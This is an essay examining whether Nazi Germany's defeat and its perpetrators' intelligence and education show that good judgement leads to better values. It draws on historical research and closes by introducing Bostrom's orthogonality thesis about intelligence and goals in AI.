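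Waldinger treated this unevenness as a natural experiment. The effect of good professors on their students is usually hard to measure, because the best students choose the best departments. Here, officials had removed professors for reasons unrelated to their students' promise. Waldinger collected records of everyone who earned a doctorate in mathematics at a German university between 1923 and 1938, and compared students whose departments had lost professors with those whose departments had not. He measured a department's quality by how often other mathematicians cited its professors. An increase in quality of one standard deviation, roughly the typical gap between a department and the average, raised a student's chance of publishing the dissertation in a leading journal by about 13 percentage points and the chance of becoming a full professor by about 10.

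The professors who stayed were less affected. In *Peer effects in science* (2012), Waldinger followed physicists, chemists and mathematicians at German universities from 1925 to 1938 and found no sign that losing colleagues, even brilliant ones, made the others in their department less productive. But departments as a whole did suffer, as he found in *Bombs, brains, and science* (2016) when he compared the dismissals with the Allied bombing of universities. Losing 10 percent of its scientists reduced a department's output by 0.2 standard deviations, and the loss persisted. Losing 10 percent of its buildings and equipment reduced output by only 0.05 standard deviations, and the department later recovered. Dismissing stars did the most damage, because they attract other good scientists.

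The regime inflicted these large losses on itself for ideological reasons, but their effects were slow. A student who had a worse supervisor in 1935 would have done most of his life's work after 1945, so the loss of training cannot explain much about the war. Many of the people Germany dismissed went to work for its future enemies, and this did harm sooner. The largest group of dismissed mathematicians eventually settled in the United States.

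### German physics and the atomic bomb

Some scientists wanted the regime to go further and reject modern physics. Philipp Lenard and Johannes Stark, both Nobel laureates, campaigned for a "German physics" free of what they considered Jewish abstraction. Their main target was Albert Einstein. According to Scientific American's *How 2 Pro-Nazi Nobelists Attacked Einstein's "Jewish Science"*, Lenard was not good enough at mathematics to understand relativity or quantum theory, and decided they were nonsense.

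If the regime had followed Stark, it would have fitted Russell's description perfectly. For a while it seemed that it might, as Stark took charge of the country's main research fund and its national physics institute and tried to control university appointments and journals. But according to Physics Today, he made powerful enemies among leading Nazis and lost his influence almost as soon as he had it. Although the regime got rid of many physicists, it kept the physics it thought it might need. In 1937 an SS newspaper attacked the physicist Werner Heisenberg as a "white Jew" for teaching Einstein's theories. Himmler had him investigated for a year and then cleared him, and during the war Heisenberg became the leading theorist of Germany's research on nuclear fission.

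In 1954 Russell called the failure to employ Jews in atomic research "one main cause of Hitler's defeat". Historians of the German bomb project give other reasons for its failure. Michael Neufeld credits Mark Walker, who wrote the most detailed account, *Hitler's Atomic Bomb*, with demonstrating that Germany never had the resources to build a bomb. Reed (2025), who reviewed the book, lists poor coordination, low priority and limited resources among the causes. The low priority was not obviously foolish, because as long as Germany seemed to be winning with ordinary weapons, it had little reason to spend heavily on a new one that might not be ready in time.

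The dates also weaken Russell's argument. The American project employed more than 100,000 people, among them many refugees from Europe, and it tested its first bomb in July 1945, ten weeks after Germany had surrendered. The dismissals could have lost Germany the war by depriving it of a bomb only if the dismissed physicists would have built one, with much less money and under heavy bombing, sooner than the United States did.

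Russell is more convincing about how the dismissals helped Germany's enemies. In 1940 Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, two physicists whom the racial laws kept out of Germany, worked out in Birmingham that a bomb would need far less uranium than people had assumed, and persuaded the British government to take the idea seriously. If the war in Europe had lasted another year, this might have mattered a great deal. But Russell also doubted that nuclear research could flourish for long in the atmosphere that Stalin had created. Soviet physicists had tested a bomb in 1949, with help from spies, and went on to build hydrogen bombs, so a brutal dictatorship can evidently do excellent physics if it does not interfere with the physics itself.

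### The firms that lost their managers

German companies also drove out capable people. In *Discrimination, Managers, and Firm Performance*, Huber, Lindenthal and Waldinger (2021) studied the holders of about 30,000 senior positions at 655 firms listed on the Berlin stock exchange. Jews made up 0.8 percent of the population in the early 1930s, but people of Jewish origin held 15.8 percent of the senior positions in these firms in 1932. On average they were more experienced, better educated and better connected to other firms than their colleagues. About a third of them were gone by the end of 1933, and practically all by 1938. Until 1938 no law explicitly forced private companies to dismiss them.

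Many firms had no Jewish managers, so Huber and colleagues could compare them with firms that did. In the firms that did, Jewish managers made up 22 percent of senior managers on average. After 1933 the average share price of these firms fell by 10.3 log points, or about 10 percent, relative to the others, and it was still down when the data end in 1943. Dividends fell by about 7.5 percent and the return on assets by 4.1 percentage points.

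Huber and colleagues tested whether these firms had suffered for some other reason, such as boycotts or hostile officials. The effect was still large among companies that the government favoured, and it did not change when they allowed for which firms the public thought of as "Jewish". Shares in those firms also followed a different course, falling only after 1935 and recovering by 1943, when non-Jews had taken all of them over. The most telling evidence is that share prices fell at firms that had lost a large proportion of their university-educated managers or of their connections to other companies, but not at firms where the Jewish managers had supplied mainly experience. It is hard to see why a boycott would have hit only the first group.

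Huber and colleagues estimate that the dismissals reduced the total market value of the listed firms by an amount equal to 1.8 percent of Germany's gross national product. The cost to the economy was probably higher, because Jews also lost lower-ranking jobs and positions in unlisted firms, hospitals and courts. Even so, Germany could afford the loss. It was a one-time loss of capital, and by the late 1930s the country was spending well over a tenth of its national product on its armed forces every year.

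Since Gary Becker's work in the 1950s, economists have called discrimination "taste-based" when people give up money to avoid a group they dislike. On this view, a company that dismissed its best director because he had Jewish grandparents was giving up profit for something it wanted, and the same could be true of the regime. In the farmer's sum, the loss counts against the policy, but a large enough v outweighs it. But Nazi doctrine described Jewish businessmen as parasites. Someone who believed this should have expected firms to do better without them, so he did not know that he was giving anything up. He may have been willing to accept the loss anyway, but he was wrong about the facts.

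### Whether the invasion of the Soviet Union was rational

Russell's main example of bad judgement was the invasion of the Soviet Union on June 22, 1941. The international relations scholars Mearsheimer and Rosato (2023) defend the invasion as a rational decision in *How States Think*. They call a foreign policy rational if it rests on a credible theory of how the world works and results from real deliberation. The leaders' goals do not matter for this test, and neither does the result, since a government can reason well and still be unlucky or badly informed.

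According to the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Book Review*, Mearsheimer and Rosato apply the test to ten decisions usually considered irrational and find that all ten pass, including the German invasion of the Soviet Union in 1941 and the Japanese attack on Pearl Harbor. The American invasion of Iraq in 2003 fails the test because a small group of officials prevented serious debate. Mearsheimer and Rosato also class racial theories as non-credible, so a decision based on Nazi race doctrine should fail too. Their verdict on the German invasion therefore depends on their claim that Germany's leaders attacked to remove what they saw as a growing Soviet threat, and not for ideological reasons.

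The historian Geoffrey Roberts (2023) answers that this may be true of the timing, but that Hitler's worldview led him to see war as the way to deal with the threat. Ideology also shaped how Germany carried out the invasion, since strategy did not require murdering Soviet Jews or enslaving the Slavs. Roberts seems right. A strategic theory can explain why Hitler attacked in 1941, but he had already written in *Mein Kampf* in the 1920s that Germany must take land from Russia, long before the Soviet army of 1941 existed.

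Roberts also questions the requirement of deliberation. Stalin consulted advisers but mostly weighed the options in his own head, and Roberts doubts that this made his foreign policy less rational than that of later Soviet leaders, who debated in committee. The German case suggests that deliberation may not make a decision more rational either. Hitler's generals planned the invasion in great detail, but nearly all of them shared his assumption that the Soviet state was weak, so their discussions did little to correct it.

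*The Wages of Destruction* (2006), by the economic historian Adam Tooze, gives the best account of how things looked from Berlin. It describes a Germany that had conquered much of Europe but still could not win. Britain had refused to make peace, and American factories were supplying it with more and more weapons. The conquered countries could not feed or fuel themselves under the British blockade, and Germany was relying on Stalin for oil and grain. Each year, Germany would grow weaker relative to its enemies. If it seized Ukraine's farmland and the oil of the Caucasus, it might be able to hold out against both Britain and the United States.

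Someone in this position can reasonably attack even if he will probably lose. If, say, waiting gave him a 10 percent chance of winning and attacking gave him 30 percent, attacking would be the better choice, and defeat would show only that the likelier outcome occurred. But Hitler had put Germany in this position by starting a war in 1939, and Tooze does not separate Hitler's strategy from his antisemitism. Hitler correctly expected American power to be turned against him, but his reasoning rested partly on a conspiracy theory that Jews controlled President Roosevelt.

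The forecast of a quick victory was the weakest part of the plan. The army could supply a rapid advance for only about 500 kilometres, half the distance to Moscow, so it had to destroy the Soviet forces near the border. In August 1941 Franz Halder, chief of the army's general staff, wrote in his diary that the Germans had expected about 200 enemy divisions and had already counted 360. Contempt for Slavs probably contributed to the mistake, but British and American military experts also expected the Soviet Union to collapse within months. The Germans had better evidence for this forecast than for anything they believed about Jews, since Stalin had killed or imprisoned many of his officers in the late 1930s and his army had then performed badly against much smaller Finland.

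Ideology most clearly damaged the German war effort after the invasion began. German troops had orders to shoot captured political officers of the Soviet army. Soviet soldiers soon learned from these shootings, and from the mass deaths of other prisoners, that surrender could mean death. In the spring of 1942 Hitler suspended the order on a trial basis, after commanders complained that it made the enemy fight harder. Many Ukrainians had hoped that the Germans would free them from Stalin, but the occupiers starved them and deported them for forced labour. These events are good evidence for Russell's claim that fanatics anger the people they want to coerce. Hitler's suspension of the order also shows that he gave up a murderous policy, at least for a time, when it got in the way of winning.

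### Stronger enemies as an explanation

Germany might have lost the war whatever its leaders believed. Most German soldiers who died were fighting the Soviet Union, which moved factories east out of Germany's reach and kept raising new armies. In 1944 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain together built about 163,000 aircraft, compared with Germany's 40,000.

The First World War offers a rough comparison. Imperial Germany did not have a Nazi ideology, and Jewish scientists worked for it, including Fritz Haber, whose method of making ammonia kept it supplied with explosives. It still ended up at war with Britain, Russia and the United States, and it lost, although it defeated Russia first. Two wars are too few to settle the question, but the earlier defeat makes it harder to attribute the later one specifically to the irrationality of Nazi ideology.

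How strongly the defeat suggests that the regime was incompetent depends on what a competent regime would have done. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a competent government with Nazi aims would have lost to this coalition 80 percent of the time, and an incompetent one 95 percent of the time. Someone who had thought the two equally likely should then raise the probability of incompetence from 50 percent to only 0.95/(0.95 + 0.80), or about 54 percent. But a competent government might have avoided fighting all three powers at once. If that cut its chance of defeat to 40 percent, the probability of incompetence should instead rise to 0.95/(0.95 + 0.40), or about 70 percent. People who cite Allied factories to explain the defeat disagree with Russell because they take the coalition as given, while he thought that Hitler's fanaticism had created it.

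Even proof that the Nazi regime was incompetent would only give reason to expect similar governments to do badly. It would not show that nobody can combine Nazi aims with good judgement, just as one greedy merchant's bankruptcy does not show that greedy people cannot run a business.

### The LessWrong discussion

In December 2009, users of LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning, argued over whether the Nazis prove that irrational people can win. *On the Power of Intelligence and Rationality* (alyssavance, 2009) argued that science and rationality had made whole civilisations powerful but did much less for individuals and small groups. Its main example was Hitler's party, which believed much nonsense and still went from nothing to ruling tens of millions of people in fifteen years.

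Several people replied that the party had not risen to power through nonsense. Hitler studied public speaking in detail, and one commenter, cabalamat, mentioned that Hitler reviewed his speeches afterwards with Goebbels, his propaganda chief, to see which parts had worked, which is close to experimental method. A person can be careful with evidence about his audience but not with evidence about Jews. Another commenter suggested that a lack of scruples may make up for a lack of rationality, because someone willing to beat up or imprison his opponents has quicker ways to gain power.

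Another copy of *On the Power of Intelligence and Rationality* gives in full a further objection, about selection. If a million irrational people set out to become film stars and ten succeed, their success does not make irrationality a good strategy. Germany had dozens of small nationalist groups after the First World War, and nearly everyone has forgotten all of them except the Nazis. The Nazis were also lucky in their timing, since they won mass support only after the Depression had put millions out of work. Neither their rise nor their fall, therefore, proves whether irrationality is a good strategy.

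The participants disagreed about whether Hitler had succeeded. Michael Vassar thought Benjamin Franklin had done far better in life and said that Hitler failed in all his goals except harming Jews and Slavs. The user wedrifid replied that Hitler had come remarkably close to an enormous prize, and that his attempt may have been a good gamble given what he wanted. DanArmak pointed out that the war's actual winner was the Soviet Union, and nobody concludes from this that communism is the rational way to run a state.

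They also disagreed about how well the regime worked. alyssavance cited the memoirs of Albert Speer, Hitler's armaments minister, as evidence that leading Nazis were inept and spent their time fighting one another. DanArmak answered with Tooze's book. Tooze thinks Speer exaggerated the earlier chaos to claim credit for fixing it, and considers the German state reasonably efficient by the standards of the time. Eliezer Yudkowsky thought one could draw "a pretty direct line" from Hitler's insanity to Germany's military defeats. alyssavance eventually accepted much of this, and concluded that irrational people had managed to take over Germany and then failed to take over the world largely through their own stupidity.

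One commenter imagined a regime with the same values but better judgement. It would have been less aggressive towards the Soviet Union, kept the United States out of the war and postponed the Holocaust until it could spare the resources. The commenter was glad the Nazis thought so little of rationality, because they could otherwise have been far more successful.

Some of these changes would have served Nazi aims better than others. Hitler declared war on the United States four days after Pearl Harbor, though his treaty with Japan did not require it. The German and American navies were already shooting at each other in the Atlantic, so war may have been coming anyway, but he gave up whatever time he might have gained. Leaving the Soviet Union alone for good, however, would have meant giving up his overriding goal. As another commenter noted, he wanted above all to conquer it and saw the war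 in the west as the distraction. Postponing the murders would have made sense only if he expected to win, for the same reasons that applied to Jewish workers.

The imagined regime is at least consistent, and a world with it would probably have been worse than ours. It is harder to say whether real people could have formed it. A Nazi with enough judgement to see that Jews did not control Roosevelt would have lost one of his reasons for hating them, and might have stopped being a Nazi.

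## The intelligence, education and conscience of the perpetrators

Able and educated Germans do not seem to have been harder to recruit to Nazism than other Germans, and the men who ran the regime do not seem to have been unintelligent, although the evidence on ability is thinner than people who cite it often suppose. We would expect the opposite in both cases if good judgement tended to free people from Nazi beliefs.

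### The Nuremberg intelligence tests

In late 1945, the American psychologist Gustave Gilbert gave an intelligence test to 21 of the surviving Nazi leaders awaiting trial at Nuremberg. He used a German adaptation of the Wechsler-Bellevue, a standard American test of the time with an average score of 100. The Vintage News (2016) and Famous Trials, a website about historic court cases, list the results, including the following.

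| Defendant | Role | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Hjalmar Schacht | Head of the central bank, economics minister | 143 |
| Arthur Seyss-Inquart | Ruler of the occupied Netherlands | 141 |
| Hermann Göring | Head of the air force | 138 |
| Karl Dönitz | Head of the navy | 138 |
| Albert Speer | Armaments minister | 128 |
| Alfred Rosenberg | Party ideologue | 127 |
| Ernst Kaltenbrunner | Heydrich's successor | 113 |
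| Julius Streicher | Publisher of an antisemitic newspaper | 106 |

The 21 defendants' average score was 128. According to The Vintage News, a score of 128 or more counted as "very superior", and about 2.2 percent of people reached it. Twelve of the defendants scored that high, whereas a random group of 21 would probably include one such person or none.

The men tested had risen to the top of ministries, armed forces and a central bank, and people who do that probably score well in any country. Nobody gave the same test to the British or American cabinet, so the results cannot show that leading Nazis were cleverer than other politicians. Hitler, Himmler and Goebbels had killed themselves before anyone could test them. The test also compares people with others of their own age, so Schacht, who was 68, could score 143 with a weaker performance than a man of 30 would have needed. But even if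 all these scores were 15 points too high, the average would be 113, still well above that of the general population.

Among the Nuremberg defendants, Streicher, the crudest antisemite, had the lowest IQ score. Schacht, who had the highest, was one of the least committed Nazis, and the tribunal acquitted him. Among the defendants between them, a higher score did not reliably go with weaker commitment to Nazism. Seyss-Inquart, who also scored high, governed the Netherlands while the Germans deported more than 100,000 Jews from there. Rosenberg scored higher than about 96 percent of people, yet he had written a commentary on the *Protocols of the Elders of Zion* that treated them as genuine. This fits the finding that intelligence does not protect people against myside bias.

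Informal impressions of intelligence are less reliable than the test. The US Army psychiatrist Leon Goldensohn, who interviewed the prisoners in 1946, described Streicher as "of below-average intelligence" (The Conversationalist, 2019), though Streicher had scored slightly above average. Goldensohn also looked for a distinctive Nazi pathology but did not find one. According to Sklar's *The Nazi Ink Blots* (2016), Gilbert and the psychiatrist Douglas Kelley both considered the defendants they interviewed legally sane but disagreed about their personalities. Kelley thought similar people could be found in any country, while Gilbert thought there was something psychopathic about the defendants.

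### Doctorates in the SS

Eight of the fifteen men at the Wannsee Conference held doctorates, six of them in law. Most senior German civil servants had studied law, so a meeting of the same ministries on any other subject would also have included many doctors of law. A legal education did not stop these men from planning genocide, but the number of doctorates among them is not evidence that education made them more likely to do so.

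In *An Uncompromising Generation* (2002), the historian Michael Wildt followed the careers of 221 leading men of the Reich Security Main Office, the headquarters from which Heydrich ran the political police and the SS intelligence service. About two thirds had university degrees and about a third had doctorates. Most were born after 1900, too late to fight in the First World War, and many had become radicals in the student politics of the 1920s. Some also commanded killing units. Otto Rasch, who had two doctorates, commanded the unit that shot more than 33,000 Jews at Babyn Yar, a ravine in Kyiv, in two days in September 1941. Otto Ohlendorf, who had studied law and economics, commanded a unit that killed about 90,000 people.

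Christian Ingrao's *Believe and Destroy* (2010) covers about 80 young academics in the SS intelligence service, including lawyers, economists, historians and geographers. Ingrao argues that they sincerely believed in Nazism. They had grown up during the First World War, which adults described as a struggle for Germany's survival, and as scholars they wrote studies that made this fear seem respectable. In his account, their training was useful to the regime because it let them turn hatred into maps, statistics and plans.

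### Party membership among the educated

The best evidence on ordinary Nazi Party members comes from Bosshart, Deter and colleagues (2026), in *Hysteresis and Selection in the Rise of Fascism*. They used an AI model to read 16.3 million images of membership cards, which cover about 11 million people. By 1945, about one in six German adults had joined the party.

Members of some educated professions joined the Nazi party at much higher rates. DrBicuspid's *Maxillofacial surgery's dark past in Nazi Germany* puts the share of doctors who joined at about 45 percent, and the US Holocaust Memorial Museum says roughly half joined the party and its organisations. *Werner Heisenberg (1901-1976)* gives a figure for nuclear physicists, though Heisenberg himself never joined.

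| Group | Share in the Nazi Party |
|---|---|
| All adults | about 17% |
| Teachers | about 25% |
| Doctors | about 45% |
| Nuclear physicists | 56% |
| Surgeons of the face and jaw (187 studied) | 62% |

Comparing doctors with all adults exaggerates the difference, because most doctors and the great majority of party members were men. If men made up 85 percent of members and half of all adults, then about 28 percent of men belonged to the party. Doctors would still be clearly overrepresented, but at about 1.6 times the rate for men rather than 2.7 times the rate for all adults.

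Fear of punishment does not explain why people joined the Nazi Party. The political scientist Jürgen Falter found no evidence that the party enrolled people by force, according to TheArticle's *Who were the Nazis?*, and about 760,000 members resigned between 1925 and 1945. Doctors had their own reasons for joining. *The Nazification of German physicians, 1918-1937* (1998) reports that they had lost money and standing in the 1920s and liked the party's biological solutions to social problems. *Why did so many German doctors join the Nazi Party early?* adds that doctors valued obedience to authority and were used to thinking about preventing contamination.

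Blum and de Bromhead (2019), in *Upward mobility of Nazi party members during the Third Reich*, found that members of Nazi organisations rose further in society than other people, mainly because people who were already rising were more likely to join. They conclude in The Conversation's *Rise and fall in the Third Reich* that the movement attracted many educated and ambitious people from the higher end of society.

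Party membership was not proof of antisemitism. Bosshart and colleagues also used a language model to sort 580 essays that party members had written in 1934 about why they joined. Only 26 percent gave antisemitism as a reason, compared with 63 percent who wrote of national renewal or order. The essays were entries in a prize competition, and the writers were mostly early and committed members. This may help reconcile the membership figures with the American survey of 1946, in which Germans with more schooling were less antisemitic. Education may have made people a little less likely to hate Jews, while also giving them careers that the party could advance.

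Bosshart and colleagues found that SS members were younger and better educated than other party members, and more often had degrees or doctorates. This is partly because the SS was more selective and required some education for its higher ranks. Its members also looked more committed. Of those whose cards carried a portrait, 39.4 percent wore Nazi insignia in it, compared with 29.5 percent of party members generally. These findings are hard to reconcile with the idea that fanatics were mainly ignorant people.

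### Ability and prejudice in modern research

Psychologists have found that people who score higher on intelligence tests are, on average, somewhat less prejudiced. Using two British studies that followed nearly 16,000 people from childhood, Gordon Hodson and Michael Busseri (2012) found that children with lower scores tended to hold more racist attitudes in their thirties. In 2015 Emma Onraet and colleagues combined 23 studies of intelligence and prejudice and found an average correlation of −0.19, where 0 means no relation and −1 means a perfect inverse relation.

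Even with a correlation of that size, many intelligent people could still be highly prejudiced. If both ability and prejudice follow a bell curve, about 2 percent of people with an IQ of 128 would be in the most prejudiced twentieth of the population, compared with nearly 5 percent of people with an IQ of 100.

The relation also depends on which groups researchers ask about. Mark Brandt and Jarret Crawford (2016) analysed a representative survey in which 5,914 Americans took a short vocabulary test and rated how warmly they felt towards many groups. People with lower scores were colder towards groups that Americans see as liberal, unconventional or something people are born into, such as ethnic minorities. People with higher scores were colder towards groups seen as conservative, conventional or freely chosen, such as Christian fundamentalists. Overall, people with high and low scores showed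 about the same amount of bias.

The Nazis saw Jews as a group that people were born into, so the American pattern suggests that more intelligent Germans should have been less hostile to them, though it doesn't suggest the same about communists. This inference is tentative, because what counts as conventional varies from place to place. Antisemitism was close to conventional in German universities around 1930, and Nazi students won control of the national student union in 1931, well before Hitler took power. Expressing coldness toward a group in a survey is also very different from being willing to shoot someone.

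### Arendt and Stangneth on Eichmann

Hannah Arendt, a German-born Jewish philosopher who reported on Adolf Eichmann's 1961 trial in Jerusalem, considered him thoughtless rather than stupid. She wrote in *Eichmann in Jerusalem* (1963) that he could not "think from the standpoint of somebody else". *Distortions of Normativity* (Pauer-Studer and Velleman, 2010) discusses her main example. During months of questioning about the murder of the Jews, Eichmann repeatedly told a Jewish police captain how unfair it was that he had never risen above lieutenant colonel in the SS, and he seemed to expect sympathy.

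Pauer-Studer and Velleman read Arendt as saying that Eichmann not only lacked pity but also misunderstood his own situation. He mistook an interrogation for a friendly talk, and he said he would like to make peace with his former enemies, as if the Jews had been an opposing army. He also claimed to have lived by Kant's categorical imperative, the principle that one should act only on rules one could want everyone to follow, and he could quote it fairly accurately. He cited his refusal to make exceptions for Jews with influential friends as proof of his principles. Arendt concluded that men like him commit crimes in conditions that make it almost impossible for them to know they are doing wrong.

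The German philosopher Bettina Stangneth had much more material than Arendt. In 1957, while still free in Buenos Aires, Eichmann spent months talking to Willem Sassen, a Dutch journalist who had served in the Waffen-SS. For *Eichmann Before Jerusalem* (2011), Stangneth pieced together the transcripts, the surviving tapes and Eichmann's own writings from those years. Eichmann told Sassen that he regretted nothing, and that he would have been satisfied if the Germans had killed all 10.3 million of the Jews they had counted. He called himself both a cautious bureaucrat and a fanatical warrior for his people. He also wrote that the drive for self-preservation is stronger than any moral demand, which seems inconsistent with following Kant.

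Eichmann was performing in both places, because in Jerusalem he was on trial for his life and in Buenos Aires he wanted old comrades to admire him. His conduct during the war is a better guide to his motives, and it supports Stangneth. In July 1944, after Hungary's head of state had stopped the deportations, Eichmann had about 1,200 more prisoners deported by train from a camp near Budapest. His staff kept the leaders of the Jewish council in their office all day so that they could not raise the alarm. If Eichmann had cared only about obeying rules and winning promotion, he could easily have used the halt as an excuse to stop.

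That episode also counts against Arendt's diagnosis. Eichmann knew what the council's leaders would do if they heard about the train, so he could take another person's standpoint when it helped him. Arendt was probably right that he could not see himself as his victims saw him, but she was wrong to treat that failing as an alternative to conviction, because a committed ideologue can have it too. The sociologist Michael Mann found the same conviction in a large sample of war criminals. According to The Wilson Quarterly's *'Ordinary' Mass Murderers?*, he placed "ideological, experienced Nazis" at the centre of the genocide. Of the men whose pre-war records survive, a third had already taken part in serious violence or had a reputation as especially fanatical.

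### Norms that pointed the wrong way

Pauer-Studer and Velleman reject Arendt's claim that every moral act was illegal under the Nazis, but they keep her idea that the regime turned morality upside down. Their explanation starts from the philosopher Barbara Herman's point that nobody can apply a principle such as "respect other people" until he can recognise which features of a situation raise a moral question. People learn to recognise these features from their society. Someone can therefore keep decent abstract principles and still apply them monstrously if his society has taught him to misdescribe the situations he faces.

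One test case is Karl Kretschmer, a pharmacist who served with a shooting unit in Russia in 1942 and wrote about the killing as it happened. He told his wife that the sight of dead women and children was "not very cheering", but that Germans were fighting for their existence in what he saw as a Jewish war. Believing this, he treated his horror as a weakness and thought the best cure was to shoot people more often until it became a habit. He had a conscience, but he used it to judge how much killing was acceptable, and he assured his family that he was not shooting "immoderately".

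Felix Landau, an Austrian SS man, thought of shooting people as a job. In his diary for July 1941 he described a wounded Pole who waved a hand out of the sand of a mass grave, pointed to his heart and called to the Germans to shoot faster. "What is a human being?" Landau wrote. A week later he noted that he felt no pity, which he found strange. Then he recorded how tired he was and how everyone had admired his work.

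Johann Paul Kremer, a professor of anatomy with a doctorate in philosophy, rejected Nazi race theory. "There is no Aryan, Negroid, Mongoloid or Jewish science", he wrote in 1943, only true or false science. He lost the chance of a university chair for publishing a paper that contradicted the party's doctrine of heredity. Yet in the autumn of 1942 he spent three months as a doctor at Auschwitz, where he attended 14 "special actions" in which the SS murdered more than 10,000 people. He compared the first to Dante's Inferno. He also chose starving prisoners whose organs interested him, asked them about their weight while they lay on the dissecting table, and collected samples as soon as an orderly had killed them.

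Pauer-Studer and Velleman suggest that Kremer's professional role drew his attention to the wrong standards, such as good research and proper medical procedure. Doctors at Auschwitz did use medical language for the killing, and compared choosing victims for the gas chambers to triage in war. But this explanation fits Kretschmer better than Kremer. Kretschmer's conscience depended on a false belief about the war, and it might have turned against the shootings if he had lost that belief. Kremer did not need Nazi biology to take part, and he called the gassing "the most horrible of all horrors" in his diary. He seems to have known what he was looking at and not to have cared enough, so more facts would not have helped him.

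Herman disagrees with Pauer-Studer and Velleman about how far the regime's teaching excuses anyone. She told them that Germans were responsible for their beliefs because they had access to a richer culture that could have made them doubt what the regime taught. Kretschmer's letters support her, since he had to keep pushing away what he called "stupid thoughts".

### An SS judge in the camps

The SS judge Konrad Morgen is the strangest example of a distorted conscience. The SS had its own courts from 1939, and Himmler expected their judges to enforce a code of honour and decency as well as military law. *Law and Morality under Evil Conditions* (Pauer-Studer, 2012) describes how this suited the regime's legal theorists, who wanted to abolish the distinction between law and morality. One of them, Reinhard Höhn, wrote that "Law is lived morality". After the war, many people blamed the opposite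 doctrine, legal positivism, for teaching German judges that a law is valid however immoral it is. Pauer-Studer answers that Nazi lawyers moralised constantly, but with values such as loyalty and race.

Morgen had courage. He lost his first post as a judge because he refused to agree to a verdict he thought the party had rigged. As an SS judge in Kraków, he pursued corrupt officers until Himmler demoted him and sent him to the Eastern Front. In 1943 Himmler recalled him to fight corruption in the concentration camps. Morgen later said he had investigated more than 800 cases and brought 200 to trial. He had Karl Otto Koch, the former commandant of Buchenwald, arrested for embezzlement and for killing prisoners without orders. The court sentenced Koch to death, and the SS shot him in April 1945, a week before American troops reached the camp. *Konrad Morgen* (2015), a biography by Pauer-Studer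 and Velleman, reports that he also charged the head of the Auschwitz Gestapo with 2,000 murders and sought a warrant for Eichmann's arrest.

In the autumn of 1943 Morgen visited Auschwitz and saw the gas chambers. He concluded that he could not prosecute anyone for using them, because Hitler had ordered the killings and his orders were law. Morgen's case against Koch relied on the same rule. Only Hitler could decide whether an enemy of the state should die, so a commandant who killed on his own initiative was a murderer.

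After the war Morgen claimed that he had used the SS code only as a lever, by asking obstructive superiors whether they did not want a pure SS. He said he had hoped to bring the system down by prosecuting the people who ran it. There may be some truth in this, but it does not fit his testimony in Frankfurt in 1964, when the code was no longer of any use to him. He told the court that he had felt his first real shock at Auschwitz in the guardroom, even though he knew that the camp had gassed several thousand people the night before. He had expected spartan order, and found SS men lying on couches with glassy eyes while young Jewish women served them potato pancakes. He found it hardest to believe that the guards and the prisoners called each other *du*, the familiar form of "you".

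The Jewish Chronicle's *The only SS judge who brought Nazis to trial* quotes Morgen's biographers, who compare his work to "straightening the pictures in a madhouse". Prosecuting Koch did some good, since Koch was a murderer. But Morgen's honesty, courage and incorruptibility did not lead him to prosecute the largest crime in front of him.

Other SS judges made the same distinction more openly. In May 1943 the SS court in Munich sentenced the officer Max Täubner to ten years in prison for massacres of Jews in Ukraine. The judges wrote that they were punishing him for acting without orders, for his cruelty and for taking photographs, not for killing Jews, whom they thought the Germans had to exterminate.

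### Himmler's speech and the cold calculator

Himmler gave the fullest statement of this morality on October 4, 1943, in the same speech to SS generals in Poznań (Posen) in which he described Jews as potential saboteurs. He said that most of his listeners knew what it was like to see a hundred or a thousand corpses lying together. He claimed that they had endured this and, apart from a few cases of weakness, had remained decent, and he called it a glorious page in their history that nobody would ever write. He told them that they had a moral right and a duty to their people to kill the Jews, but no right to take even a watch or a cigarette for themselves.

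Arendt observed that Himmler's rhetoric turned his men's pity toward themselves. A man who felt sick at a mass grave could think of the terrible things he had to watch for Germany's sake instead of the terrible things he was doing to other people. Himmler also ridiculed Germans who agreed that the Jews must go but each wanted to spare one decent Jew they knew. He understood that knowing a Jewish person weakened belief in the doctrine, and he taught his men to treat that knowledge as a temptation.

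Because Himmler claimed a moral right and a duty, the philosophers' arguments apply better to him than to the imagined Nazi who makes no moral judgements. Putnam could point out that the right depended on a falsehood, since Himmler justified it by saying that the Jews had wanted to kill the Germans. Hare could ask whether the duty would still hold if Himmler turned out to be Jewish. Neither argument would likely have changed his mind.

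These men valued loyalty, duty, cleanliness, hard work and honesty about money, and they considered their coldness a virtue they had achieved with effort. The picture of the Nazi as a cold calculator without values therefore does not fit them. It also makes little sense in theory, because someone with no values would have had no reason to murder anyone.

Albert Speer, who said he would have "sold my soul like Faust" for the chance to design a great building, is probably the closest to the calculator among the leaders. The New Atlantis presents him as a warning to engineers, a brilliant organiser who raised arms production under heavy bombing without looking closely at what it was for. Speer encouraged this flattering view at Nuremberg, where he denied knowing about the extermination and escaped a death sentence. But his office had driven tens of thousands of Jews from their homes in Berlin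 to make way for his building plans, and his factories used slave labour from the concentration camps. He mostly wanted ordinary things for himself, such as fame, large commissions and Hitler's friendship, and he was willing to let other people suffer and die for them.

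## The argument that more intelligent agents will have better goals

Ability and education did not keep people out of the SS. Some writers still expect minds far more intelligent than ours to have better goals, and they reject Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, or at least the conclusions that people draw from it. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson counts the defeat of Nazi Germany as evidence for this view.

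### What the orthogonality thesis claims

Bostrom pictures intelligence and final goals as the two axes of a graph, with a possible mind at more or less every point. A machine of any intelligence could have the sole final goal of counting the grains of sand on Boracay, or of making as many paperclips as possible. He thinks people find this hard to accept because every mind they know well is human. Hannah Arendt and the British comedian Benny Hill seem very different to us, but their brains were nearly identical compared with the range of minds that could exist.

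The words "more or less" allow for a few exceptions. A very simple system could not hold a very complicated goal, and a mind that urgently wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. The thesis also concerns only intelligence in Bostrom's sense, which is close to instrumental rationality. Parfit may be right that it is irrational not to care about future agony if it will fall on a Tuesday, but someone with this attitude could still be an excellent planner.

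People use the name "orthogonality" for at least three claims.

| Claim | What it means | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Possibility | A highly intelligent mind could have almost any final goal | A proof that some goals are incompatible with high intelligence |
| Independence | Nobody can predict a mind's goals from its intelligence | A correlation between intelligence and goals |
| Bad goals | The highly intelligent machines that people are likely to build will have harmful goals | Evidence that the usual ways of building them produce decent goals |

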